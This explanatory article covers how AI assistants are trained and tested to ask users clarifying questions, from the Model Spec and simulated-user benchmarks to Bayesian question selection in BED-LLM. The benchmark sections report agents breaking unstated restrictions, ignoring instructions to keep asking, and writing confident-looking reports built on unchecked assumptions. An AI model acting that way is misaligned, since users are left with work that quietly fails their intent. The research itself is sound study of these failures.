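# Training AI assistants to ask clarifying questions about what users want

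## Why do assistants need to ask what users want?

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user, before or during a task, to learn what the user wants. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need to ask these questions because people leave things out of their requests. For example, a host who types "Plan a dinner for my guests on Saturday" has not said whether the guests prefer rice or potatoes, or whether one of them has a nut allergy. The request is *underspecified*, meaning that it fits several different dinners and the host cares which one is planned. The host's *intent* is what the host wants from the task, including whatever the request leaves unsaid. Most methods for training assistants to ask about intent date from 2024 to 2026, but they draw on much older theories of information, decisions and conversation.

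People normally leave details out of their requests, and this is mostly harmless. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that ambiguity lets speakers omit whatever the listener can infer from context. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, add that nobody could say everything. A written prompt that specified every shadow and texture in a picture might have to be as large as the picture itself. In their example, a user wants an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of, and the wood matters more if the picture is meant to advertise furniture. The host with guests on Saturday likewise has no view on most details, such as the colour of the napkins, and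 would find a question about each one tiresome, so the assistant has to identify the few omissions that could spoil the dinner.

### Guessing, asking, and offering a draft

An assistant asked for a dinner menu can guess what the host wants and present roast potatoes and almond cake as the finished menu. It can also ask whether anyone has an allergy before writing anything. Or it can draft a menu of risotto for six, state that it assumed nobody avoids dairy or nuts, and let the host correct it.

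The October version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), the public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, has the assistant weigh the risk of a wrong assumption against the bother of a question. Before asking, the assistant should look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the assistant should ask a question first, because a completely generic card would be little help. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counts asking which city first as a mistake. The difference seems to be that the user can correct a wrong guess about Rochester with one more line of typing, and a right guess saves a turn, whereas a generic card is unlikely to suit anybody.

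OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further revisions of the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for developers who build on its models, describes a similar choice for the model between asking up to three precise questions and giving two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. The draft has also become a product feature. Since March 2026, ChatGPT's GPT-5.4 Thinking model has been able to show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works.

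Drafts often work well, but they rely on the host noticing what is wrong. A host who wanted potatoes will notice the rice, but may not think about the almonds in a romesco sauce. The assistant can fix this by writing "I have assumed no nut allergies" above the menu, though this makes the draft almost a question. A wrong assumption may also be hard to undo if the assistant acts on the draft by ordering the ingredients or writing to the guests. OpenAI wants the assistant to seek confirmation before actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies.

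### Missing wishes, missing facts, and wishes not yet formed

The choice between rice and potatoes is a missing wish. The host knows which would suit the table but hasn't said so, and a question will bring it out. The nut allergy is a missing fact, which is true or false whatever the host wants. The host may not know about it, and the best source may be a guest or an old email. Other wishes are missing because the host hasn't formed them yet. A host who has never thought about whether the evening should be formal or relaxed will have to decide when asked, perhaps with help from the options in the question.

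Dai, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* that real users bring goals that are incomplete, exploratory or even inconsistent over time. In one of their examples, a shopper looking for a toy excavator truck starts with "I need something to keep him busy". Their experiments, however, fix the toy from the start and let only the shopper's description of it develop. This simplification is reasonable for testing whether an assistant can find out what a user wants, but it leaves out shoppers who start with no toy in mind.

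Clarifying questions don't fix gaps in the assistant's own knowledge. Zhang and Choi use the example "Who won the US Open?" A model might answer Novak Djokovic when the user meant the women's singles, and asking which event the user meant would fix that. If the model had no record of the tournament, the same question would waste the user's time. In the dinner case, an assistant that doesn't know whether romesco contains nuts should look it up rather than ask the host. Zhang and Choi also argue that an assistant need not ask about an ambiguous request when one reading is far more likely than the rest. The right amount of asking also depends on whether the user values speed or care more.

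The case for asking users what they want assumes that an assistant should serve their intent and not just follow their wording. A recipe for walnut loaf could follow a host's instructions exactly and still be wrong for a guest with a nut allergy. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, commits itself to serving intent in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which it uses in training. The document rejects "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" as an account of helpfulness and asks instead for care for people's deep interests and intentions.

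### How training shapes whether a model asks

An assistant is built on a *language model*, a program that gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probabilities depend on the model's internal numbers, often billions of them. Developers set these numbers by running the program over an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the words that actually came next. A model that has had only this training continues the text it is given, so after the dinner request it might well write more of the host's message.

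Developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests with good replies. If the reply to every dinner request in the examples is a full menu, the model will learn to write menus. If some replies ask about allergies, it will learn to ask some of the time, though copying examples teaches it little about when a question helps.

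To produce human preference labels, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these labels and use its predictions to score new replies. A label usually covers a single reply, so a rater who compares a complete menu with a clarifying question may well pick the menu and never learn that one of the guests could not eat it. This may be part of the reason assistants ask so few questions.

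*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The model produces many replies, or whole conversations, and each one receives a numerical score, the *reward*. Training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more probable. It does this by changing the *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each possible next move in a conversation. For an assistant, the policy is the language model itself. If asking about allergies raised the reward, the model might respond to the dinner request with an allergy question one time in twenty before training and nine times in ten afterwards. How closely the reward matches the host's real interests depends on how well the developers design it.

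Trial and error takes far more conversations than people could take part in. Researchers therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays a user with a known intent and answers the assistant's questions. In 2023 *CLAM*, a paper on ambiguous questions, showed that a language model given privileged information can simulate users, which allows clarifying conversations to be tested automatically. M R and colleagues use a simulator for training. They remove some of the details from a detailed description of a photograph, then let the assistant question a simulator that has the full description but is instructed never to volunteer anything. The reward is the share of the removed details that appear in the assistant's final description.

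A dinner-planning version would give the simulator a hidden note, "rice; Ana cannot eat nuts", and reward the assistant for a menu with rice and without almonds. Unlike a simulator with such a note, a real host sometimes has no answer ready.

### What the assistant believes about the user

The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible intents, and its *prior* is its belief before the user answers any question. Suppose that of every 100 hosts who type the dinner request, 60 want rice and 40 want potatoes, so the prior for rice is 60 percent. The assistant asks what the host served last time, and the host answers "paella". Suppose also that 45 of the 60 who want rice would name a rice dish, as would 10 of the 40 who want potatoes. Then 45 of the 55 hosts who name a rice dish want rice, so the belief in rice rises from 60 to about 82 percent. A direct question,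 "rice or potatoes?", would probably have moved it further.

No one can read such a table directly from a language model, so Dai and colleagues infer the belief from the model's answers. After each turn, they have the model rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation. For some models, they also collect a confidence score for each candidate and treat these scores as the belief. It is less clear whether the scores match whatever determines the model's next question.

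An assistant deciding what to ask should consider the harm a wrong guess could do as well as how unsure it is. Suppose it is planning a dinner and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a guest has a nut allergy. It is much less unsure about the allergy than about whether the guests want rice. Asking about the allergy is still better, because a wrong guess about nuts could kill someone, while a wrong guess about rice would only disappoint them.

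### Older ideas about sharing the work

Researchers were studying when software should ask questions long before today's chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user, and several apply almost unchanged to today's assistants. The software should take its uncertainty about the user's goals into account and use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while allowing for the chance that a question will bother the user needlessly. It should consider the user's attention when deciding when to act. When unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. Users should be able to dismiss poor guesses easily and refine results. The software should also remember recent exchanges and keep learning from its users.

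Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a person had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut waited. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the person to edit. When it couldn't determine a day and time, it could show the whole week and let the person choose. LookOut had an easier job than a modern assistant. It only had to judge whether the user had one particular goal, which it learned to do from about 1,000 sorted messages, whereas the host of the dinner could want many different things.

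In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that ordinary conversation depends on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold mutually. What someone says becomes part of the common ground only once both sides believe the listener understood it. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Her echo is a clarifying question, and on their account Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until he answers hers. The understanding only has to be "sufficient for current purposes", so the host and the assistant can settle for a rough understanding about the rice but should agree on exactly which nuts the allergy involves.

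Clark and Brennan also help to explain why people send short requests. In their account, speakers try to keep down the work that both sides do together, and a rough attempt with a quick repair often takes less joint work than a perfect utterance. So a host who types one line and waits for questions is behaving sensibly, as long as the questions come. Typing takes more effort than speaking, and changing speakers takes more effort on a keyboard than face to face, so people fit more into each typed turn. An assistant that spreads five small questions over five messages may therefore try a user's patience more than the same questions would in person.

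### How asking can go wrong

Asking doesn't always reveal what the user wants. The assistant may ask about the napkins instead of the nuts, ask so many questions that the host gives up, or write the same menu whatever the answer. Current models often act too early, without asking anything. *Under-asking* is acting when asking would have been better, and *over-asking* is asking when acting would have been better.

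A question can also change what the user wants. "Shall I do potatoes, like most people?" will probably lead more hosts to choose potatoes than an open question would, including some who wanted rice and some who had not thought about it. In a summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes a balance between not steering users with an agenda and working to understand their goals. Understanding a host's goals without steering is difficult because the assistant learns them by asking, and every question draws attention to some options over others. There is little risk of this when asking about a guest's allergy, since the wording cannot change whether the guest has one, but there is more when asking about a side dish. A host who came to want potatoes because of the question may be just as pleased with the dinner as one who wanted them all along, so the host's satisfaction will not reveal that anything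 changed.

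## Do current assistants find out what users want?

Current assistants often fail to find out what a user wants when the first request is vague. Some begin work after a turn or two, and others ask many questions without learning what matters. Their developers have said, in fairly general terms, that they want assistants to do better.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", which leaves much to the model's judgment. OpenAI wants to prevent mistakes such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists an earlier version of the rule among the document's guidelines, which are defaults that users and developers can override.

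In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith rely even more on judgement. They generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules, partly because rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that training a narrow habit can change a model's behaviour more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does the person no good, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. A model trained always to ask before acting could presumably go wrong in the same way. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so finding out what models do takes observation and experiment.

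### Vague requests in real conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its tool Clio, which uses a language model to label each conversation and shows researchers only grouped results. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Anthropic's other products for longer, more independent work.

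Most users started with loosely worded goals. When a mistake would have had serious consequences, they were somewhat more precise, but mainly they talked for longer, about 12 turns compared with 6 or 7 for trivial tasks.

Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7 percent of the conversations. A vague request was the only cause in 18.8 percent of the conversations with friction, and in another 42.0 percent, the request was vague and Claude then misread it. Vague requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30 percent of all the conversations.

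This figure may include conversations in which Claude asked a sensible question, because the definition of friction is broad enough to cover a round of clarification. Conversations with friction often ended productively, as about 62 percent did when users corrected a misunderstanding directly. There is also little evidence that the labels are right for a quarter of a million conversations from Claude.ai. The researchers first tested them on WildChat, a separate collection of chatbot conversations. They compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations per category, found 56 percent agreement, and reworded the instructions until agreement on those same conversations reached 100 percent.

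The count also misses failures that users didn't notice. For example, if a host serves the romesco without thinking about the almonds in it, the conversation contains no sign of trouble. Nobody recorded what these users had in mind, so the data can't show how often a question from Claude would have helped.

### Recovering a hidden task

Testing whether an assistant finds out what a user wants requires knowing the answer in advance. Dai and colleagues ensure this by taking complete tasks from existing tests and hiding most of the details. The tasks involve buying a particular product on Amazon, producing a professional document such as a letter offering to buy a commercial property, or carrying out a job on a computer's command line.

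A language model rewrites each task as three opening requests that vary in vagueness. For the toy excavator, the vaguest is the shopper's "I need something to keep him busy". The middle version mentions a fun toy that will hold his attention, and the most concrete one describes a little kid who loves big construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys. The simulated user starts with only the opening request in mind. After each exchange, another model, which has access to the real task, updates the simulated user's idea of what it wants, adding only details that the conversation has plausibly brought up. The simulated user answers briefly and can say that it has no preference yet.

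The assistant has up to 15 turns. It is instructed to ask one short question per turn until it is confident, and then to commit, which means ending the conversation and starting the task. It succeeds if it ranks the real task first among the 15 candidates when it commits. In shopping, the 14 wrong candidates are the top Amazon results for the same kind of product. In professional work and coding, a language model makes them by changing details of the real task, such as the buyer, the address and the deposit in the property letter. A model that saw no conversation picked the real task 3 percent of the time in professional work and 7 percent in coding, no better than the 7 percent expected from chance, so the list of candidates alone doesn't reveal the real task.

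The researchers tested 14 models with step-by-step reasoning off or as low as possible: three sizes of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Gemini models, five sizes of Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. When the opening request was as vague as possible, the models recovered the real task on average 22 percent of the time in shopping, 28 percent in professional work and 32 percent in coding. The table shows one model from each of four families. The ranges for Claude and Gemini cover both families together.

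| Model | Turns before committing | Shopping | Professional work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 to 5.9 | 13% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.7 to 5.9 | 14% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 to 8.5 | 16% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-5.4 committed to an answer after one or two turns even though its instructions told it to keep asking. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, held the longest conversations in the table but did about as badly, so longer conversations alone were not enough. Models that committed early in one domain also did so in the others, which suggests that early commitment depends more on the model than on the task. The setting also seems to matter, however. In a separate shopping trial with real users who already had a product in mind, GPT-5.4 took about 12 turns.

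Some misses on this test wouldn't bother a user. When the opening request was concrete, average success rose to 88 percent in professional work and 78 percent in coding, but only to 28 percent in shopping. The shopping candidates all come from one Amazon search, and a parent might be just as happy with a different excavator. So a score of 22 percent doesn't mean that 78 percent of shoppers would be disappointed, but it does show that the models weren't narrowing down the options much. Lack of shopping skill can't explain this, because all 14 models scored between 81 and 88 percent at ranking products for a complete search request.

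### Are people better at it?

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, each questioning the simulated user about one of five products. They picked the right product 48 percent of the time. They worked with the most concrete opening requests, so their score isn't comparable to the 22 to 32 percent above. On the same five products, the median model scored about 25 percent and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 37 percent.

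People's lead over the median model is large, but their lead over GLM-5.1 is only a little bigger than the statistical error in a sample this small. The lead also varied by product: people did far better than nearly every model on an antacid and on wellington boots, but most models beat them on dog treats. People scored below all 14 models on a second measure, which gives credit for ranking the right product near the top and subtracts a little for each turn. Perhaps they chose their first pick carefully and paid little attention to the order of the rest.

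In a follow-up test, the models read transcripts of the human conversations and guessed the product. The median model's score rose from about 25 to 49.5 percent, slightly above the score of the people who had asked the questions. So the models could work out what the user wanted when someone else had asked the questions, and their weakness was in conducting the conversation themselves. People may have asked better questions or just more of them.

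The trial where GPT-5.4 took 12 turns also compared simulated users with real ones. People described products they had bought before, and three models tried to identify the products. The models succeeded 41 percent of the time with real users and 42 percent with simulated versions of those users. This supports using the simulator for users who already know what they want, as everyone in the trial did.

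### What a little training changed

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task in two ways. They used fine-tuning on 500 selected conversations, and reinforcement learning that gave a higher reward the higher the right product ranked when the model committed, with a penalty if it used all 15 turns without committing. A separate copy of the model, unchanged by training, did the ranking, so the model being trained could raise its reward only by having more useful conversations.

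On about 300 new shopping tasks with the vaguest opening requests, the original model found the right product 15 percent of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 20 percent and reinforcement learning to 24 percent, with slightly shorter conversations. Qwen3.5-35B, a larger model from the same family, scored 54 percent on the shopping test without this training.

Training changed the model's confidence more than its accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the share of conversations ending in a wrong choice made with high confidence fell from 53 to 19 percent, but the share ending in a wrong choice made with less confidence rose from 32 to 58 percent. An assistant with low confidence could ask another question or warn the user, but this one made a choice anyway. The experiment covered one small model and one domain, so it can't show whether stronger models would gain as much.

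### Agents that carry on without asking

Newer models have come out since these tests, but later studies have found similar results for *agents*, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks with complete instructions and made six faulty versions of each, in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four *harnesses*, which are the programs that supply a model with information and run its tools.

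The agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with complete instructions, but in only 12.5 percent when the goal was missing. Across the faulty versions of the instructions, agents in three of the four harnesses (the software around the model) asked for clarification in only about 9 to 11 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent in the fourth, NullClaw. Developers can apparently change how often a model asks by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

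Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as having failed. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing those runs with the same agent's results on the complete instructions. This raised success by 24 points when goals were missing, but by only 3 points when restrictions were missing, because the agents so rarely asked about restrictions. They finished 77.5 percent of the tasks with missing restrictions and broke at least one unstated restriction every time. Missing restrictions are easy to overlook because an agent can finish the task without noticing the gap, whereas an agent with no goal soon gets stuck.

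*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write long research reports. The team first collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers to see what people leave out of their questions. In 176 of 203 cases where someone rewrote a question, the final version added information, most often the time, place or group of people the question was about. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in existing tests and gave the edited questions to three agents, one based on GPT-5.4.

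Most of the time, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports answered the original question less well, but the sources they cited supported their claims about as often as before, so a reader could easily mistake such a report for a good answer.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which would explain why the reports with stated assumptions were worse. The tests also had no user to read the assumption and correct it. The results are therefore evidence against stating an assumption and then continuing for many steps, but they don't show whether a short draft that the user can correct works well.

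### Asking about the facts that matter

An agent that asks plenty of questions may still ask about the wrong things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called Ask2Decide, which has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of out-of-date records. An *operator*, played by a person or a simulator, has notes about today that are missing from the records, for example that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00 rather than 11:40.

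A solver, a program that searches for the best possible plan, measures how much each hidden fact matters. It considers the problem with and without the fact, and searches for the single plan with the best worst-case result across the two. The loss that this plan still risks is the value of the fact, a worst-case form of the "value of information" in decision theory. If the same plan is best in both problems, the value is zero and there is no point in asking. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing it. The price of maltose is worth asking about because it does change the recipe.

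Many of the facts that affect the best plan resemble others that don't. For example, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds as important as vehicle 1's deadline but doesn't change the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds of fact equally often, whereas one that thinks about its plan should mostly learn those that affect it.

Before the main test, Tang and colleagues checked how real people answer. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions with an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The participants had the notes and could see whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7 percent of replies.

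This affects what a test with simulated users can show. With people, the agent's plan was unworkable in 33 percent of sessions at first and 8 percent after revisions. With the ordinary simulator, the figures were 49 and 6 percent, so the agent looked worse at the start and slightly better at the end. Tang and colleagues therefore built a new simulator that copied the participants' habits, including leaving out the correcting fact, and used it for the main test. The participants weren't real dispatchers, though, and a dispatcher whose drivers were about to leave might explain more.

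In the main test, three of the four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered before making their first plan, and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alikes. Some of these facts came up without the agent asking. If we count only the facts it had asked about, the ranges drop to 36 to 39 percent and 27 to 31 percent. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked fewer than one question per task on average and learned almost nothing.

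All four models usually produced an unworkable first plan, with GPT-6.1 Sol doing so in 58 percent of tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash in 98 percent. When the models received every hidden fact at the start, the figures ranged from 5 to 28 percent, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. Having a plan rejected helped the agents recover, even when they had asked almost nothing. GLM-5.3 Flash's share of unworkable plans fell to 58 percent this way. In real use, a vehicle may already have left by the time someone rejects the plan.

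The test is harder than ordinary work because the operator answers only questions about a specific vehicle, person or other item, not general ones such as "any other constraints?" A real dispatcher would probably answer that question, at least in part, so the scores may understate how well an agent would do in a real depot. The rule does show whether an agent can pick out the facts that matter by itself. On the 17 larger tasks that the solver could still solve exactly, the models showed almost no sign of this ability. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37 percent of the facts that mattered and 39 percent of the look-alikes.

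## Which question tells the assistant most?

An assistant that can ask only a few questions needs a way to compare them before it asks any. Statisticians have worked on the similar problem of choosing an experiment. Suppose a chemist can run only one more test to learn about an unknown quantity. In *Bayesian optimal experimental design*, the chemist starts from a belief about the quantity, works out how each possible result would change that belief, and picks the test that should reduce the uncertainty most on average. The method also works for an assistant if we treat a clarifying question as the experiment, the answer as the data, and the user's intent as the unknown quantity.

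The usual way of scoring an experiment, by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, goes back to Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Lindley took his measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's work on communication. The score depends on what the experimenter already believes, so the same question can be useful at the start of a conversation and useless three turns later.

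### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Shannon's measure is *entropy*. To calculate it, multiply each probability by its logarithm to base 2, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in *bits*. If rice and potatoes are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and it is 0 if the assistant is certain of one of them. At 60 percent rice and 40 percent potatoes, the entropy is still 0.97 bits. Eight equally likely dinners have an entropy of 3 bits. A yes-or-no question that halves the list removes one bit, so three such questions are enough to find the right dinner.

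A question's *expected information gain* is how much it should lower the entropy of the intent. The assistant doesn't know the answer in advance, so it calculates the entropy that each possible answer would leave and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 hosts want rice, and the assistant asks what the host served last time. Of the 100 hosts, 55 name a rice dish, which raises the belief in rice to 82 percent and leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. The other 45 name something else, which lowers the belief in rice to 33 percent and leaves 0.92 bits. The average is 0.79 bits, so the expected gain is 0.97 − 0.79 = 0.18 bits. Asking "rice or potatoes?" would gain the full 0.97 bits if every host named the one they wanted.

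A surprising answer can leave the assistant less sure than it was. If it was 90 percent sure of rice and the host mentions buying a sack of potatoes, its belief might drop to 50 percent. On average, though, answers don't raise the entropy if the assistant updates its belief correctly.

### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

There are two ways to calculate the gain, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) treats them as equivalent:

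gain = H(intent) − average H(intent once the answer is known)

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer once the intent is known)

The two formulas agree because we can add up the combined uncertainty about the intent and the answer in two ways. We can take the uncertainty about the intent and add what would remain about the answer once we knew the intent, or take the uncertainty about the answer and add what would remain about the intent once we knew the answer. Both sums give the same total, and setting them equal and rearranging shows that the two formulas are equal.

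The formula based on answers shows why some questions are poor. Suppose rice and potatoes are equally likely, and the assistant can ask either "rice or potatoes?" or "do you want something traditional?" Hosts always answer the clear question correctly. Sixty percent of those who want rice say yes to the vague one, and so do 40 percent of those who want potatoes.

| | "Rice or potatoes?" | "Something traditional?" |
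|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left once the intent is known | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |

The assistant can't predict the answer to either question, since both answers are equally likely. But the answer to the vague question would be almost as hard to predict even if the assistant already knew what the host wanted, so the assistant learns very little from hearing it. A yes raises its confidence in rice only from 50 to 60 percent. The assistant would learn less from thirty such questions, answered independently, than from the clear question.

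Lindley wanted to help scientists gain knowledge, not reach decisions. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Bernardo justified expected information gain in terms of decisions in 1979. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability to each possible intent, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that the expected information gain is then the number of points an answer is expected to add. A forecast of 50 percent scores −1 and a correct, certain forecast scores 0, so the clear question is worth one point.

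The most informative question may not be the one that matters most, however, because a host cares more about serving a good dinner than about making accurate predictions. With a 5 percent chance of a nut allergy, the earlier question about it gains at most 0.29 bits of information, compared with up to 0.97 bits for the question about rice.

### Doing the calculation with a language model

Using these formulas in a chatbot takes extra work, because the possible intents are endless and nobody has written down how likely each one is. A language model can supply a list of intents and their probabilities. In 2023, *Asking Clarifying Questions using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* reported that this approach led to better questions in a simplified web-shopping task.

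Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, developed a more general procedure that works with existing language models and needs no further training. They tested it mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Suppose the target is a famous person, and the answers so far show that he is a man born in the 20th century. The next turn goes like this:

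1. The model lists people who fit, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. It writes the list in one go, with instructions to vary the names.
2. The model checks each name against every earlier answer. If it gives an answer that was actually received less than a 20 percent chance of being right for that person, the procedure discards the name. The remaining names count as equally likely, and those that survive the next answer stay on the list for the following turn.
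3. The model proposes 15 questions that should divide the list into roughly equal groups.
4. For every name and every question, the model gives the probability of each answer. The procedure puts these probabilities into the answer-based formula to estimate each question's gain.
5. The procedure asks the question with the highest gain, records the answer and starts again.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with these figures, in bits:

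| Question | Uncertainty of the answer | Uncertainty left for a known person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Nobody on the list was born in Antarctica, so the answer to that question is certain to be no. The answer about metal is hard to predict, but it would be just as hard to predict even if the person were known to be Hugh Laurie. Asking whether the person is European divides the names fairly evenly, and the answer for each name is almost certain.

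The procedure uses the answer-based formula because language models handle uncertainty about short answers better than uncertainty about long descriptions. A model can write a plausible paragraph about what a user wants, but the probability it gives that paragraph depends on the wording as well as the meaning, which isn't a problem with answers like "yes" and "no". For the same reason, when an assistant is trying to find out what program a user wants, Choudhury and colleagues suggest defining the intent by the program's output, since many different pieces of code do the same job. The drawback of using short answers is that the procedure can ask only multiple-choice questions.

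### Results on 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues ran the game with six language models and three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things. One copy of the model asked the questions without seeing the list of targets, and another copy, which knew the target, answered them. The table shows the percentage of targets that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified by the end of the game.

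| How the question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Model reasons, then asks | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Least predictable answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Model picks from BED-LLM's questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without discarding candidates | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

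Splitting the candidates evenly is the strategy a good human player would use, and it accounts for most of the improvement on animals. It assumes that each candidate has one definite answer to each question. That assumption works better for "does it have feathers?" than for "is this person controversial?", which may be why BED-LLM's lead is larger on celebrities. With 100 targets per set, the standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so BED-LLM's lead over choosing the question with the least predictable answer is unclear for animals (93 to 88) but convincing for celebrities (86 to 64).

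The method depends on discarding candidates that contradict earlier answers. Without this step, GPT-4o did worse on animals than when it asked questions freely. Language models often suggest candidates that conflict with what they have been told. After being told that the target was male and associated with civil rights, the smaller GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The calculation also improves results. GPT-4o identified 93 percent of the animals with it, but only 70 percent when it used its own judgement to choose among the same candidate questions.

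BED-LLM beat simple prompting by an average of 40 points across all 18 combinations of model and target set. It also did better when a different model gave the answers. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. However, Dai and colleagues found that models from 2026 still struggled to ask useful questions about shopping. BED-LLM is also slower, taking two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 26 minutes for simple prompting. When Choudhury and colleagues let that model ask 50 questions per game, the other methods caught up somewhat, so part of BED-LLM's advantage is that it reaches the answer in fewer questions.

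BED-LLM doesn't plan beyond the next answer. This can be a mistake, because a question that reveals little by itself may lead to a much better one. For example, learning that the dinner is for a religious holiday might not settle the menu, but it would help the assistant decide what to ask next. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* that choosing one question at a time can be arbitrarily worse than planning several steps ahead, though planning is hard to compute.

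### From guessing animals to guessing tastes

The animal in 20 Questions is definite, and most questions about it have a correct answer. People's tastes are vaguer, so Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film preferences. They took 200 people's ratings from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and had OpenAI's o3 model write a paragraph about each person's tastes. A language model then played a user with those tastes.

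The assistant asked five questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". After every answer, it recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked its own questions. The benefit was smaller than in 20 Questions and was clearest when the assistant and the simulated user were different kinds of model.

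Choosing the question with the least predictable answer had worked well on animals, but here it was no better than simple prompting. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a question about ice cream. A stranger's favourite flavour is hard to predict, so the question looks informative, but the answer reveals nothing about their taste in films. Almost any question about an animal reveals something about it, whereas questions about a person's tastes can easily be irrelevant.

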